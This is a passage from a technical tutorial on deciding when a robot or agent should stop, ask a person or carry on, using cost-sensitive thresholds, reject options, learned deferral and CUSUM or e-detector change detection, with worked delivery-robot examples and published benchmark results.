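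Setting a threshold this way requires a lot of data. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the next shift to 1%, engineers need 99 clean shifts, or 792 hours. The shifts must also be interchangeable, and 99 summer shifts don't reliably predict false alarms in the first shift with snow. For winter operation, the engineers need winter recordings or a threshold that adapts as conditions change.

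## Weighing the costs of stopping, asking and carrying on

A threshold set from clean runs limits how often the robot stops unnecessarily, but it doesn't reflect how much delay or harm a stop or an accident would cause. If a stop wastes a second and a missed danger could injure someone, the threshold should allow many false stops. Decision theory offers a way to work out how many.

### The cost-minimising rule

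Let p be the probability that the robot is in danger now, given everything it has observed. Let F be the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a miss, which here means carrying on into danger. If correct decisions cost nothing, stopping costs (1 − p) × F on average and carrying on costs p × M. Stopping is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 10,001.

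Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version of this rule and warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. The cost table supplied with a widely used German loan dataset breaks this condition. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Similarly, a robot loses the same second by stopping whether or not the danger is real. Correct stops can be assigned a cost of zero only if M is the extra cost of carrying on into danger instead of stopping.

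The robot has to estimate p from the base rate b and its evidence, such as a novelty score. The *likelihood ratio* L is how many times likelier that evidence is in danger than in normal operation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), are L × b/(1 − b), so the robot should stop when:

L > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

If danger has a base rate of one in 100,000 and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, stopping is justified once the evidence is about ten times as likely in danger as in safety (99,999 / 10,000). At that threshold, the odds of danger are only 1 to 10,000, so about 9,999 in 10,000 stops made on such evidence are false. They are still worth making, because 10,000 false stops do no more harm than one miss. Stops based on stronger evidence are correct more often.

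| Base rate of danger | L needed if a miss costs 100 false stops | 10,000 false stops | 1 million false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Where the table shows a value below 1, the robot should stop even without any sign of danger, so in practice it shouldn't be driving there.

A detector trained on artificial data needs a correction before its output can be used as p. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of jammed and normal steps, and it gives a 99% probability that the wheel is jammed. The odds are 99 to 1 in the training data, but with a base rate of one in 100,000 they fall to 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction. The formula assumes that jammed steps and normal steps each look the same on the street as in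 training. The robot should still stop, because 0.1% is well above the threshold of 1 in 10,001.

The likelihood ratio is also the best score for an operator who sets a limit on false alarms instead of stating costs. In Huffman's (1980) statement of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that thresholds the likelihood ratio has the fewest misses of all tests with a given limit on false alarms. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, but would not guarantee that they were right in any particular case.

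The cost rule and the alarm budget can lead to very different decisions. For the detector that catches 95% of dangerous steps and alarms on 1% of normal ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95, far above the 10 required. In a shift with 2.88 dangerous steps, the detector prevents about 2.7 misses, which together would be as bad as 27,360 false stops, and it raises only 2,880 false alarms. Under the cost rule, the agent should therefore stop about every ten seconds.

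The arithmetic is right, but it sets F to the cost of one isolated stop. A robot that stops every ten seconds may never finish a delivery, and people may start to ignore its alarms. The cost of each false stop rises as stops become more frequent, so the operator has to work out F for the rate of stopping the rule would produce.

### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned costs to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. A rejection usually has a lower cost than an error. *Learning with Rejection* gives ordering more medical tests and passing a caller to a human representative as examples of rejection.

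Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of t and a correct answer has a loss of 0. If the most probable class has probability q, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − q. *Chow's rule* is to reject when this is more than t, that is, when q < 1 − t.

For example, the delivery robot might have to read a pedestrian signal as "walk" or "don't walk". If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as answering wrongly, the robot should answer only when one of the two has a probability above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the robot only has to determine whether the probability of "walk" is above 80%, below 20% or in between, not its exact value.

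Rejecting more cases leaves fewer errors. If r(t) is the share of cases rejected and e(t) is the share accepted and answered wrongly, the relation that Chow published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is:

e(t) = (integral of r(s) from 0 to t) − t × r(t)

The best threshold for the probability of error equals how bad a rejection is relative to an error. Suppose a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error and the threshold is 0.2. Cases right at the threshold have a 20% chance of error, so rejecting another 100 of them prevents 20 errors on average. Those rejections do as much harm as 20 errors, so the operator gains nothing by rejecting more.

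Suppose the robot's chance of misreading a signal is spread evenly between 0 and 50%. Then r(t) = 1 − 2t and e(t) = t²:

| Cost of a rejection | Share rejected | Errors among all signals | Errors among accepted signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% |

An engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejections, without labels, but only if the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when those estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

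### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. If glare washes out the pedestrian signal, the robot might give "walk" and "don't walk" 50% each, and the rule correctly rejects the input. But the two probabilities have to add up to 100% even when the robot mistakes the green cross outside a pharmacy for a signal. Because the cross is green, the robot might give "walk" 99%, and the rule would accept that answer.

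Adding an "unknown" class doesn't solve this. Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that nobody can estimate the distribution of that class from training data. Unfamiliar inputs need a separate test, such as measuring their distance to the nearest training examples.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the two cases *ambiguity rejection* and *novelty rejection*. Ambiguity rejection is for errors that more data won't remove, like those at the awning and the bolted gate. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike the training data, for example because a sensor has broken. A novelty detector usually works as a filter in front of the agent, so it is easy to add to an existing system and the reason for each rejection is clear. But because the filter doesn't take the agent's mistakes into account,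 it may reject unfamiliar cases the agent handles well and pass familiar ones it handles badly.

A robot that has to avoid both kinds of error needs to combine the two tests. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best combination, for their way of weighing the errors, is a simple sum:

score = expected loss on a normal input + w × (likelihood if novel / likelihood if normal)

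The weight w depends on how serious it is to accept a novel input compared with rejecting a normal one, and on the share of normal inputs that the system must accept. If both errors are equally serious and the system must accept 90% of normal inputs, w is 0.9. Suppose the washed-out signal has an expected loss of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Its score is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.59. The pharmacy cross, with an expected loss of 0.01 and a ratio of 5, scores 4.51. An ordinary clear signal might have 0.01 for both and score 0.019. A threshold of 0.3 rejects the washed-out signal and the cross and accepts the clear signal.

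Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn this rule from normal data alone without further assumptions, which is also true of novelty detection itself. Their method estimates the likelihood ratio by adding an unlabelled mixture to the normal data.

### When stopping is dangerous

A classifier is finished with an input once it rejects it, but a robot that stops can still be in danger where it stands. Stopping on a pavement carries little risk, while a robot that stops on a crossing may be hit by a car.

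Let S be the cost of stopping when the danger is real, for instance because a robot with a failing wheel gets stranded in the road. The rule becomes:

p > F / (F + M − S)

Suppose a false stop on the pavement causes 1 unit of harm, a stop in real danger adds none, and a miss causes 10,000. The robot should then stop when the probability of danger is above 0.01%. If a false stop on the crossing causes 500 units and a correct one still causes 6,000, the threshold is 500 / (500 + 10,000 − 6,000), or about 11%. If stopping in danger causes as much harm as carrying on, the robot should never stop on the crossing, and should leave it before responding to the alarm.

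A stop also changes what the robot has to decide next. Suppose it halts by the flapping awning because the probability of danger is 1 in 5,000, twice the threshold on the pavement. A second later the probability hasn't changed, so under the same rule the robot stops again, even though waiting hasn't removed the danger. Passing the awning has a one-time expected cost of 10,000 / 5,000 = 2, while waiting costs 1 every second. If nothing is likely to change, the robot should take a detour if one costs less than 2, and otherwise pass immediately.

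When an agent chooses between stopping, asking and carrying on, it should weigh the expected later consequences of each option as well as the immediate ones. Later consequences are hard to calculate for a robot on an unfamiliar street, because its predictions are least reliable there. An engineer can at least give every stop a way to end, such as a time limit after which the robot backs away or calls someone.

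### Slowing down, looking again and asking

Most robots have more choices than stopping and carrying on. The following invented costs count the delay and the expected harm together, in units of one false pavement stop:

| Response | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Cheapest when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10,000 | below 0.017% |
| Slow down | 1 | 4,000 | 0.017% to 0.54% |
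| Halt and ask a person | 20 | 500 | 0.54% to 14% |
| Hand over control | 60 | 250 | 14% to 74% |
| Shut down and wait for a technician | 200 | 200 | above 74% |

Being able to slow down saves the person's time, because without that option the robot would have to ask whenever the probability of danger was above 0.21%, instead of 0.54%. Slowing down does little harm on an empty pavement, but it may be worse than carrying on when the robot is halfway across a road.

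The robot can also pay for more information before it chooses. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* sets out this option for a person deciding between two hypotheses, who can postpone the decision at a fixed cost and take another observation. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.1%. Carrying on then costs 10 on average and slowing down costs 5. A second look costs 1, catches 90% of dangers and gives a false warning in 1% of safe cases. After a warning, the probability is about 8%, so the robot asks a person. Without one, it is about 0.01%, so the robot carries on. The average cost is:

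1 for the look + 0.65 for asking after a warning + 1 for the dangers that the look misses = 2.65

A second look helps only if it provides new evidence. If the glare is still in the camera, the robot spends time looking again and learns nothing. Turning the camera or moving half a metre may help more than taking another picture from the same place.

Asking has a cost that Chow's rule leaves out, because the person can also be wrong. Methods for *learning to defer* train a system to decide when to pass a case to a person, ideally when:

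system's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Suppose the robot would misread 30% of washed-out signals, a remote operator looking at the same image would misread 25%, and making a call is a tenth as bad as an error. The call isn't worth making, since 0.30 is less than 0.25 + 0.10. The robot might do better to wait for a cloud to block the sun. A fixed threshold on the robot's own confidence wouldn't account for this, because it doesn't vary with how useful asking would be.

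Learned deferral can also fail in unfamiliar cases. At the pharmacy cross, the operator would almost never be wrong, but the robot estimates its own chance of error at 1% and doesn't ask. To learn when the operator does better, the system needs records of what both would have done in similar cases, and an unprecedented case has no such records. The robot therefore needs a novelty score as a separate reason to ask.

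The operator's time is limited too. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers cases where nobody can put a precise cost on a rejection but the system can process only a limited number of them. The operator can then cap the share of cases the system rejects. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three ways to set up the problem: state the cost of a rejection, cap the average loss on accepted cases, or require the system to accept a minimum share. They prove that all three lead to the same form of rule, which rejects a case when its expected loss is above a threshold.

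An alarm budget therefore implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has stated one. Suppose staying within the budget requires a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1,000. With a base rate of one in 100,000, this threshold is the best choice only if a miss costs about 100 times as much as a false stop. If the operator believes the true ratio is 10,000, the budget is too small, and they should hire more people, give the robot less disruptive responses or get a better detector.

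### Whether detectors prevent accidents

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether novelty alarms come early enough to prevent accidents. They trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 trials. They then made five changes, ran 100 trials with each, and counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

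They compared three detectors. The first measured the distance from the current state to the nearest state in normal recordings. The second, an LSTM (a neural network with a memory), predicted several steps ahead. The third was PEDM, the ensemble detector that samples many possible next states. All three did well on the usual measure, AUROC, averaging 0.89 or 0.90.

Haider and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores. They then replayed every trial that had ended in an accident and worked backwards from the accident until they found a step where freezing the arm would have prevented it. An alarm was in time only if it came before that point. PEDM did best on average:

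| Change | Accidents in 100 trials | Preventable by freezing | PEDM's AUROC | Accidents with an alarm in time | Accident-free trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
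| Box moving at 0.25 m/s | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

On average, PEDM raised an alarm in time for 65% of accidents, but it also raised alarms in 81% of trials without an accident. The other two detectors raised alarms in time for 52% and 55% of accidents, and in about 85% of accident-free trials. The arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the accident on average, depending on the change. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are overly sensitive and can't distinguish dangerous novel situations from harmless ones.

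The moving box shows that AUROC is a poor guide to safety. PEDM distinguished it from a normal box almost perfectly, but detected it in time to prevent only 29% of the accidents. Most of that shortfall came from the fallback, because freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents. PEDM was apparently in time for 20 of those 27, since the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of trials only if they are out of all 68. A better fallback, such as lowering the box gently, might have prevented more accidents than a better detector.

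Despite the high false-alarm rates, PEDM's alarms were correct about novelty even when no accident followed, because all these trials contained a real change. Converted back to trials, the percentages give about 122 timely alarms and 227 unneeded ones. If each alarm had frozen the arm, the detector would have been worthwhile as long as an accident was worse than about two interrupted trials.

But every trial in that count had a disturbance. If only one trial in 1,000 had one, and a tenth of normal trials triggered an alarm, the arm would freeze needlessly about 400 times for each accident prevented. The study also didn't let the alarms control the arm, so it measured whether there was time to act, not how many accidents a complete system would have.

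### If nobody can state the costs or probabilities

Besides the base rate of an unknown danger, these rules need the cost of a miss, which is also unknown. Dalitz concedes that costs are often hard to quantify and so partly arbitrary, even when the task is reading characters. The likelihood ratio also requires knowing how likely a particular score would be if the danger were present, and the engineer doesn't know this for a danger that nobody has imagined.

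Rough ranges can still settle some decisions. Suppose the base rate is between one in 10 million and one in 10,000, and a miss is between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a false stop. The likelihood ratio needed for stopping is then between 0.1 and 10,000. The robot should stop if the observed ratio is above that range and carry on if it is below. In between, the answer depends on the assumptions, which is a good reason to choose a less disruptive response such as slowing down. Drummond and Holte (2005) similarly recommend comparing classifiers by their expected costs over a range of possible costs, not at a single guess.

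Planning for the worst case requires no probabilities, but it makes the robot stop every time if any danger is conceivable, because the worst result of carrying on is always worse than the worst result of stopping. Minimising the greatest possible regret barely helps. Under that rule, a robot that may choose at random should stop with probability M / (F + M), where M is the harm from a miss and F is the harm from a false stop. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, that probability is 99.99%.

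Worst-case rules are more useful when the engineer restricts which cases count. For example, the 100 safe shifts gave the earlier limit of three dangerous events per 100 shifts. If each event lasts one step, the base rate is at most about one in 10 million.

This also limits how many false alarms can be worthwhile, even if nobody knows what the danger looks like. A detector can't catch more than 100% of dangers, so an alarm's likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the false-positive rate. Stopping at every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if:

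false-positive rate < (M / F) × b / (1 − b)

If one miss is as bad as 10,000 false stops, the detector can raise at most about one false alarm per 960 normal steps, or 300 a shift. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 2,880 a shift, which is over the limit however good it is at catching danger. The engineer still has to choose how many false stops are as bad as one miss, and the limit rises in proportion to that number. At a million, 2,880 false stops a shift could be worthwhile.

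## Adding up evidence over time: delay against false alarms

A threshold on single scores works well for a jammed wheel but poorly for a small change that lasts. Suppose the delivery robot's drive belt begins to slip, so that each step covers 9.5 centimetres instead of 10, a change of one standard deviation. To keep to one false alarm per shift, a detector that looks for short steps one at a time needs a threshold of about 4.5 standard deviations. It then alarms on about one slipping step in 4,200, so it takes seven minutes on average to detect the slip. But if the detector averages 100 steps, the standard deviation of the average is only a twentieth of a centimetre, and the slip is obvious after ten seconds.

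In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier detectors for agents because they decide from each step's score and ignore the history. In their example, a smudge on a robot's camera lens causes a long series of readings with the same small error, none of which need look strange on its own.

### Page's cumulative sum

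The standard way to add up such evidence is the *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It works like this:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. At each step, compute the logarithm of the reading's likelihood ratio, comparing changed conditions with normal ones.
3. Add this to the total. If the result is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold h.

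If errors follow a normal distribution and the change is one standard deviation, the log-likelihood ratio is x − 0.5, where x is the shortfall in standard deviations. The rule is then:

new total = max(0, old total + x − 0.5)

Here is a run with a threshold of 4, in which the belt starts to slip at step 5:

| Step | Shortfall x | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
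| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The largest shortfall is only 2.1 standard deviations, but the detector raises an alarm on the sixth slipping step. (A threshold of 4 keeps the example short. On a real robot it would cause a false alarm about every half a minute.)

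Resetting to zero matters because normal steps lower the total by 0.5 on average. Without the reset, a full shift of normal driving would bring the total to about −144,000, and the belt would have to slip for another whole shift to cancel that out. With the reset, the total always measures the evidence for a change starting at whichever earlier step gives the highest sum. In the example, that is step 5, which is when the change began.

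### The best achievable tradeoff

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The *mean time between false alarms*, which statisticians call the average run length to false alarm, is the average length of normal operation before a false alarm. The average detection delay is harder to define, because the delay can depend on when the change happens and on the readings just before it. If the total is already at 3 when the belt starts to slip, the alarm comes sooner than if it is at zero.

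Lorden (1971) settled this by taking the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he measured the average delay for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable readings before it. He then looked for the procedure that minimises this delay among those whose mean time between false alarms is at least a chosen number γ. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) improved on this with a result that *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) describes as exact optimality for any γ of at least 1. If the readings are independent and the engineer knows both distributions, no procedure has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at the same rate of false alarms.

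Lorden's criterion uses the worst case for the readings before the change. According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Pollak suggested keeping the worst moment of change but averaging over the readings before it. This may be closer to what an operator wants to know about a robot that has driven normally for hours. CUSUM's exact optimality applies to Lorden's criterion, though, so another procedure may do slightly better on Pollak's.

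### How long detection takes

Lorden also found how the best delay grows, in a formula that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates:

delay ≈ log γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the normal one, which is the average amount each step adds to the total after the change. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a CUSUM with threshold h has a mean time between false alarms of at least eʰ, so a threshold of log γ makes that mean at least γ. The delay is this threshold divided by D.

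For normally distributed errors, D is half the square of the change, measured in standard deviations. For the slipping belt, D = 0.5. One false alarm per shift means γ = 288,000, whose natural logarithm is 12.57. The delay is therefore 12.57 / 0.5, or about 25 steps, which takes 2.5 seconds, compared with seven minutes for the threshold on single steps.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Allowing only one false alarm per 100 shifts raises the delay from 25 steps to about 34. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because D falls with the square of their size. A change of a quarter of a standard deviation has D = 0.03125 and takes about 400 steps, or 40 seconds, to detect.

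The bound also overestimates the false alarm rate. For the slipping belt, a threshold of 12.57 would actually give about one false alarm every six shifts, so engineers who set the threshold from clean runs could lower it a little.

The following approximate delays, in steps, are for detectors set to allow at most one false alarm per shift:

| Change in standard deviations | CUSUM designed for that change | CUSUM designed for a change of 1 | Threshold on single steps |
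|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 7,600 | 92,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 190 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Adding up evidence helps most with small changes. The simple threshold detects a change of six standard deviations as fast as the best CUSUM does, and faster than a CUSUM designed for a smaller change.

### If nobody knows what the change will be

A novelty detector is meant for changes that nobody has described, so the engineer can't write down the likelihood ratio that CUSUM needs. The table shows how a wrong guess about the size of the change delays the alarm. A CUSUM designed for a change of one standard deviation subtracts 0.5 at each step, but a change of a quarter of a standard deviation adds only 0.25 on average. The total therefore tends to fall even after the change, and the alarm sounds only after a chance run of high readings, which takes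 about 13 minutes to occur.

One remedy is to design for the hardest change that matters. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proves that, under certain conditions, a CUSUM built for the least favourable pair of distributions has the shortest worst-case delay over a range of possibilities. If the engineer cares about any change of at least half a standard deviation, the hardest case is a change of exactly half. A detector built for that case takes about 34 steps to detect the slipping belt, instead of 25. The extra nine steps are reasonable because the engineer doesn't have to know the size of the change, but the engineer still has to know its direction and the shape of the distributions.

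A *generalised likelihood ratio* estimates the size from the data. At each step, the detector tries every possible starting point for the change, finds the size that best fits the readings since then, and keeps the highest log-likelihood ratio. For normally distributed errors with n readings since the supposed start, this is:

(sum of the n readings)² / 2n

In the ten-step example, the best starting point is again step 5. The six readings from step 5 onward add up to 7.5, so the value is 7.5² / 12, or 4.69. This is slightly higher than the CUSUM total of 4.5 because the best-fitting change is 1.25 standard deviations, not 1. The formula also responds to changes in either direction. But the detector can fit random noise more easily when it can choose the size of the change as well as the start, so the threshold has to be higher. The detector also has to compare many starting points at every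 step. In practice engineers search only a recent window, so the detector may miss changes too small to show up within it.

Both methods still assume a shape for the distribution of normal scores. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) drops that assumption and keeps a guarantee on false alarms. Suppose a gambler opens a new account with 1 unit at every step and keeps using it to bet that a change began at that step. If conditions are normal and the bets are at best fair, the accounts together hold on average no more than the gambler has paid in, 1 unit per step.

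The *e-detector* is the total in these accounts, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches γ. At a false alarm, the accounts hold at least γ units. On average they can't hold more than the gambler has paid in, and the gambler pays in one unit per step, so the average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps. This bound holds for any γ, not only for very large ones.

The bets have to be fair without anyone knowing the full distribution. Suppose a novelty score runs from 0 to 1 and averages at most 0.1 in normal operation. The gambler can multiply every account by:

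1 + 2 × (score − 0.1)

A score of 0.6 doubles the accounts, while a score of 0 cuts them by 20%. In normal operation the multiplier averages at most 1, whatever the distribution looks like. If a fault raised every score to 0.6, the total would pass 288,000 after about 18 steps.

The factor 2 sets the size of the bet, and the best size depends on the unknown change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector, so an engineer can mix bets of different sizes without weakening the guarantee. With ten bets, averaging divides the value of each by ten, so the best one has to grow ten times as large to reach the alarm threshold. By Lorden's formula, this adds log 10 / D to the delay, or about 5 steps for the slipping belt and 74 for a change of a quarter of a standard deviation.

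### Why agents break the formula

E-detectors still need the score to average at most 0.1 at every step, given everything that came before it. When low sun dazzles the camera, one high score makes the next more likely, and the guarantee fails. CUSUM has the same problem. If the dazzle raises the readings to two standard deviations, each adds 1.5 to the total, which passes the alarm threshold of 12.57 on the ninth of 40 dazzled steps. The readings did change, but only for four seconds.

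Weaker correlation also makes detection harder. If the step errors have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, fading steadily over longer gaps, each new reading mostly repeats the last one, and the information per step falls by a factor of 19. Even the best detector then needs about 480 steps to detect the slipping belt instead of 25. If the engineer ignores the correlation and keeps the threshold of 12.57, the detector raises false alarms more than once a minute, because ordinary runs of short steps look like lasting changes. A partial remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and add up only the unpredicted part.

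Nasvytis and colleagues also tested a change in correlation, using noise that stayed the same size but became correlated over time. Their detector, DEXTER, summarises each sensor's recent history in statistics such as averages, peaks and autocorrelations, and scores how unusual these are. In the simplest setting, a single stream of numbers, DEXTER with a CUSUM took about 20 steps to raise an alarm. PEDM, the ensemble that finds the nearest simulated outcome, also had a CUSUM but took 200 steps, which appears to be the value recorded when no alarm was raised. Because the noise was no larger than before, PEDM's score barely changed, so the CUSUM had little evidence to add up.

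Differences between the phases of a task matter more for CUSUM than for a detector that checks single steps, because CUSUM adds up a bias that is far too small to pass a threshold in one step. If readings at people's doors average one standard deviation above those on the street, a CUSUM that treats the street readings as normal will alarm after about 25 steps at every door. The engineer has to subtract each phase's normal average from its readings before adding them up.

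Finally, an agent's actions affect the evidence. If the robot detects that it is falling behind and speeds up the motor, its steps return to 10 centimetres although the belt is still slipping. A detector that measures only the distance covered loses the signal, so it should compare the distance with the motor command. Some faults appear only during certain actions. If the belt slips only on turns and a tenth of steps are turns, a detector that uses all steps gets on average a tenth as much information per step, even if it weighs turns correctly, and the delay rises from 25 steps to about 250.

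### Smoothing and CUSUM in simulated agents

A simpler way to use recent history is to average the last few scores. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested this in six simulated environments, including LunarLander and several walking robots. Its detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict the current state from the next. It scores how far the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods is from its normal value at the same point in the task, then averages the scores over a window.

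With faults of moderate severity, widening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. At ten checks a second, the wider window adds 0.4 seconds of delay. An operator who needs faster detection could use a window of 5 or 10 steps.

These delays are so short partly because the study allowed many false alarms. It set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 5% of normal steps caused an alarm, which would be 14,400 a shift for the delivery robot. PEDM was much slower with a higher threshold. Its delay averaged 12.5 steps in this study, but 271.9 in the earlier LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, which set the threshold at the highest clean score. The environments and faults also differed, but Mittag and colleagues attribute the long delay mainly to the threshold.

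The methods that accumulate evidence did badly. Averaged over all levels of severity, the delays were:

| Detector | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|
| ACTI with a 20-step window | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 46.4 |
| DEXTER with CUSUM | 131.8 |
| CUSUM | 182.5 |

This doesn't contradict Moustakides, because the CUSUM in the study met none of his conditions. It had no model of the changed distribution. It standardised each raw state variable, such as a lander's height, and added up the deviations from that variable's overall average instead of adding up prediction errors. A lander that starts high above its average height would add to the total for much of an ordinary descent. Clean runs then produce high totals, which raise the threshold that a real fault has to pass.

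One of the faults supports this explanation. It shuffled the values of some state variables over time, so each variable kept its usual range but its values were out of order. CUSUM's AUROC was below chance, between 0.37 and 0.48, in all five environments where the study used this fault. In a normal run, a variable stays on one side of its average for many steps and the deviations build up. Shuffling mixes high and low values, so the deviations cancel out and the faulty run scores lower than the clean one.

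Comparing each score with the normal value for that timestep, instead of a single overall value, also shortened ACTI's delay by 16 steps. The study's CUSUM had no such correction. Adding one and running the CUSUM on prediction errors would probably help a lot, but the study didn't test a CUSUM on ACTI's corrected scores.

The study's measure of delay also put accumulation at a disadvantage. It counted the first alarm after the fault as a detection, even if it was a coincidence. A detector that alarmed at random on 5% of steps would therefore have a delay of about 20 steps without detecting anything. CUSUM raises alarms on just as many clean steps, but its total stays high once it has risen, so these alarms come in a few long stretches and seldom fall just after a fault. When a detector never alarmed, the study recorded the delay as the number of steps left in the run, which was several hundred.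 An average of 182.5 may combine some quick detections with many misses.

The 85 extra steps DEXTER needed with CUSUM are also partly due to a much stricter limit on false alarms. Alone, DEXTER could alarm on 5% of clean steps. With CUSUM, its threshold came from the highest total in each clean run, so only about 5% of clean *runs* should contain any alarm. The stricter limit is closer to what an operator needs, but a fair comparison would give both versions the same mean time between false alarms.

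### When a single step should be enough

CUSUM minimises the average delay, so a long delay counts as only somewhat worse than a short one. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* points out that this may be the wrong aim if the change is brief and detecting it late is as bad as missing it. A robot rolling towards a kerb, for example, has to detect the change before it reaches the kerb. At 10 centimetres a step, it travels 2.5 metres in the 25 steps that a CUSUM needs to detect a change of one standard deviation.

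The engineer can work out the deadline and see which changes the detector can catch in time. Suppose a downward-facing sensor first registers the drop 80 centimetres ahead, and the robot needs 50 centimetres to brake. That leaves 30 centimetres, or three steps, to detect the drop. With one false alarm per shift, D has to be at least 12.57 / 3, or about 4.2, which corresponds to a change of 2.9 standard deviations. The formula is rough for such short delays. If the drop changes the reading by less than that, adding up evidence won't detect it in time for the robot to brake.

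A detector should alarm immediately on an extreme reading, but a CUSUM designed for small changes can fail to do so. Starting from zero, it needs a single reading of about 13 standard deviations to pass its threshold of 12.57 at once, so after a reading of 8 it waits at least one more step. Running a single-step threshold alongside the CUSUM, and alarming when either one triggers, fixes this.

Splitting the allowed false alarms between the single-step threshold and the CUSUM has little effect on either, as with two scores. The threshold rises from about 4.5 to 4.6 standard deviations, and the CUSUM takes 1.4 steps longer to detect the slipping belt. The results of Nasvytis and colleagues also support a combination. Under severe disturbances in the pole-balancing task CartPole, PEDM with CUSUM raised an alarm within 1 to 3 steps on average, while DEXTER with CUSUM took 50 or more. Under minor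 disturbances DEXTER was faster, taking 42 to 48 steps, while PEDM took 76 to 200.

An engineer who combines a CUSUM with a threshold on single steps should also limit how much one step can add to the CUSUM. Without a limit, a single corrupted camera frame can trigger the CUSUM, which is meant to detect lasting changes. If no step can add more than 3, the CUSUM takes at least five steps to pass its threshold of 12.57, and the bad frame triggers only the single-step alarm. The robot can then respond to the two alarms differently, for example by slowing down after one extreme reading and calling a person only when the evidence has built up.

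Slowing down also gives the detector more time. At half speed the robot needs a quarter of the braking distance, or 12.5 centimetres. That leaves 67.5 centimetres to decide, which at 5 centimetres a step is 13 steps instead of three. At the same false alarm rate, the robot can detect a change of about 1.4 standard deviations before it reaches the kerb.

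## Updating the detector without learning to accept danger

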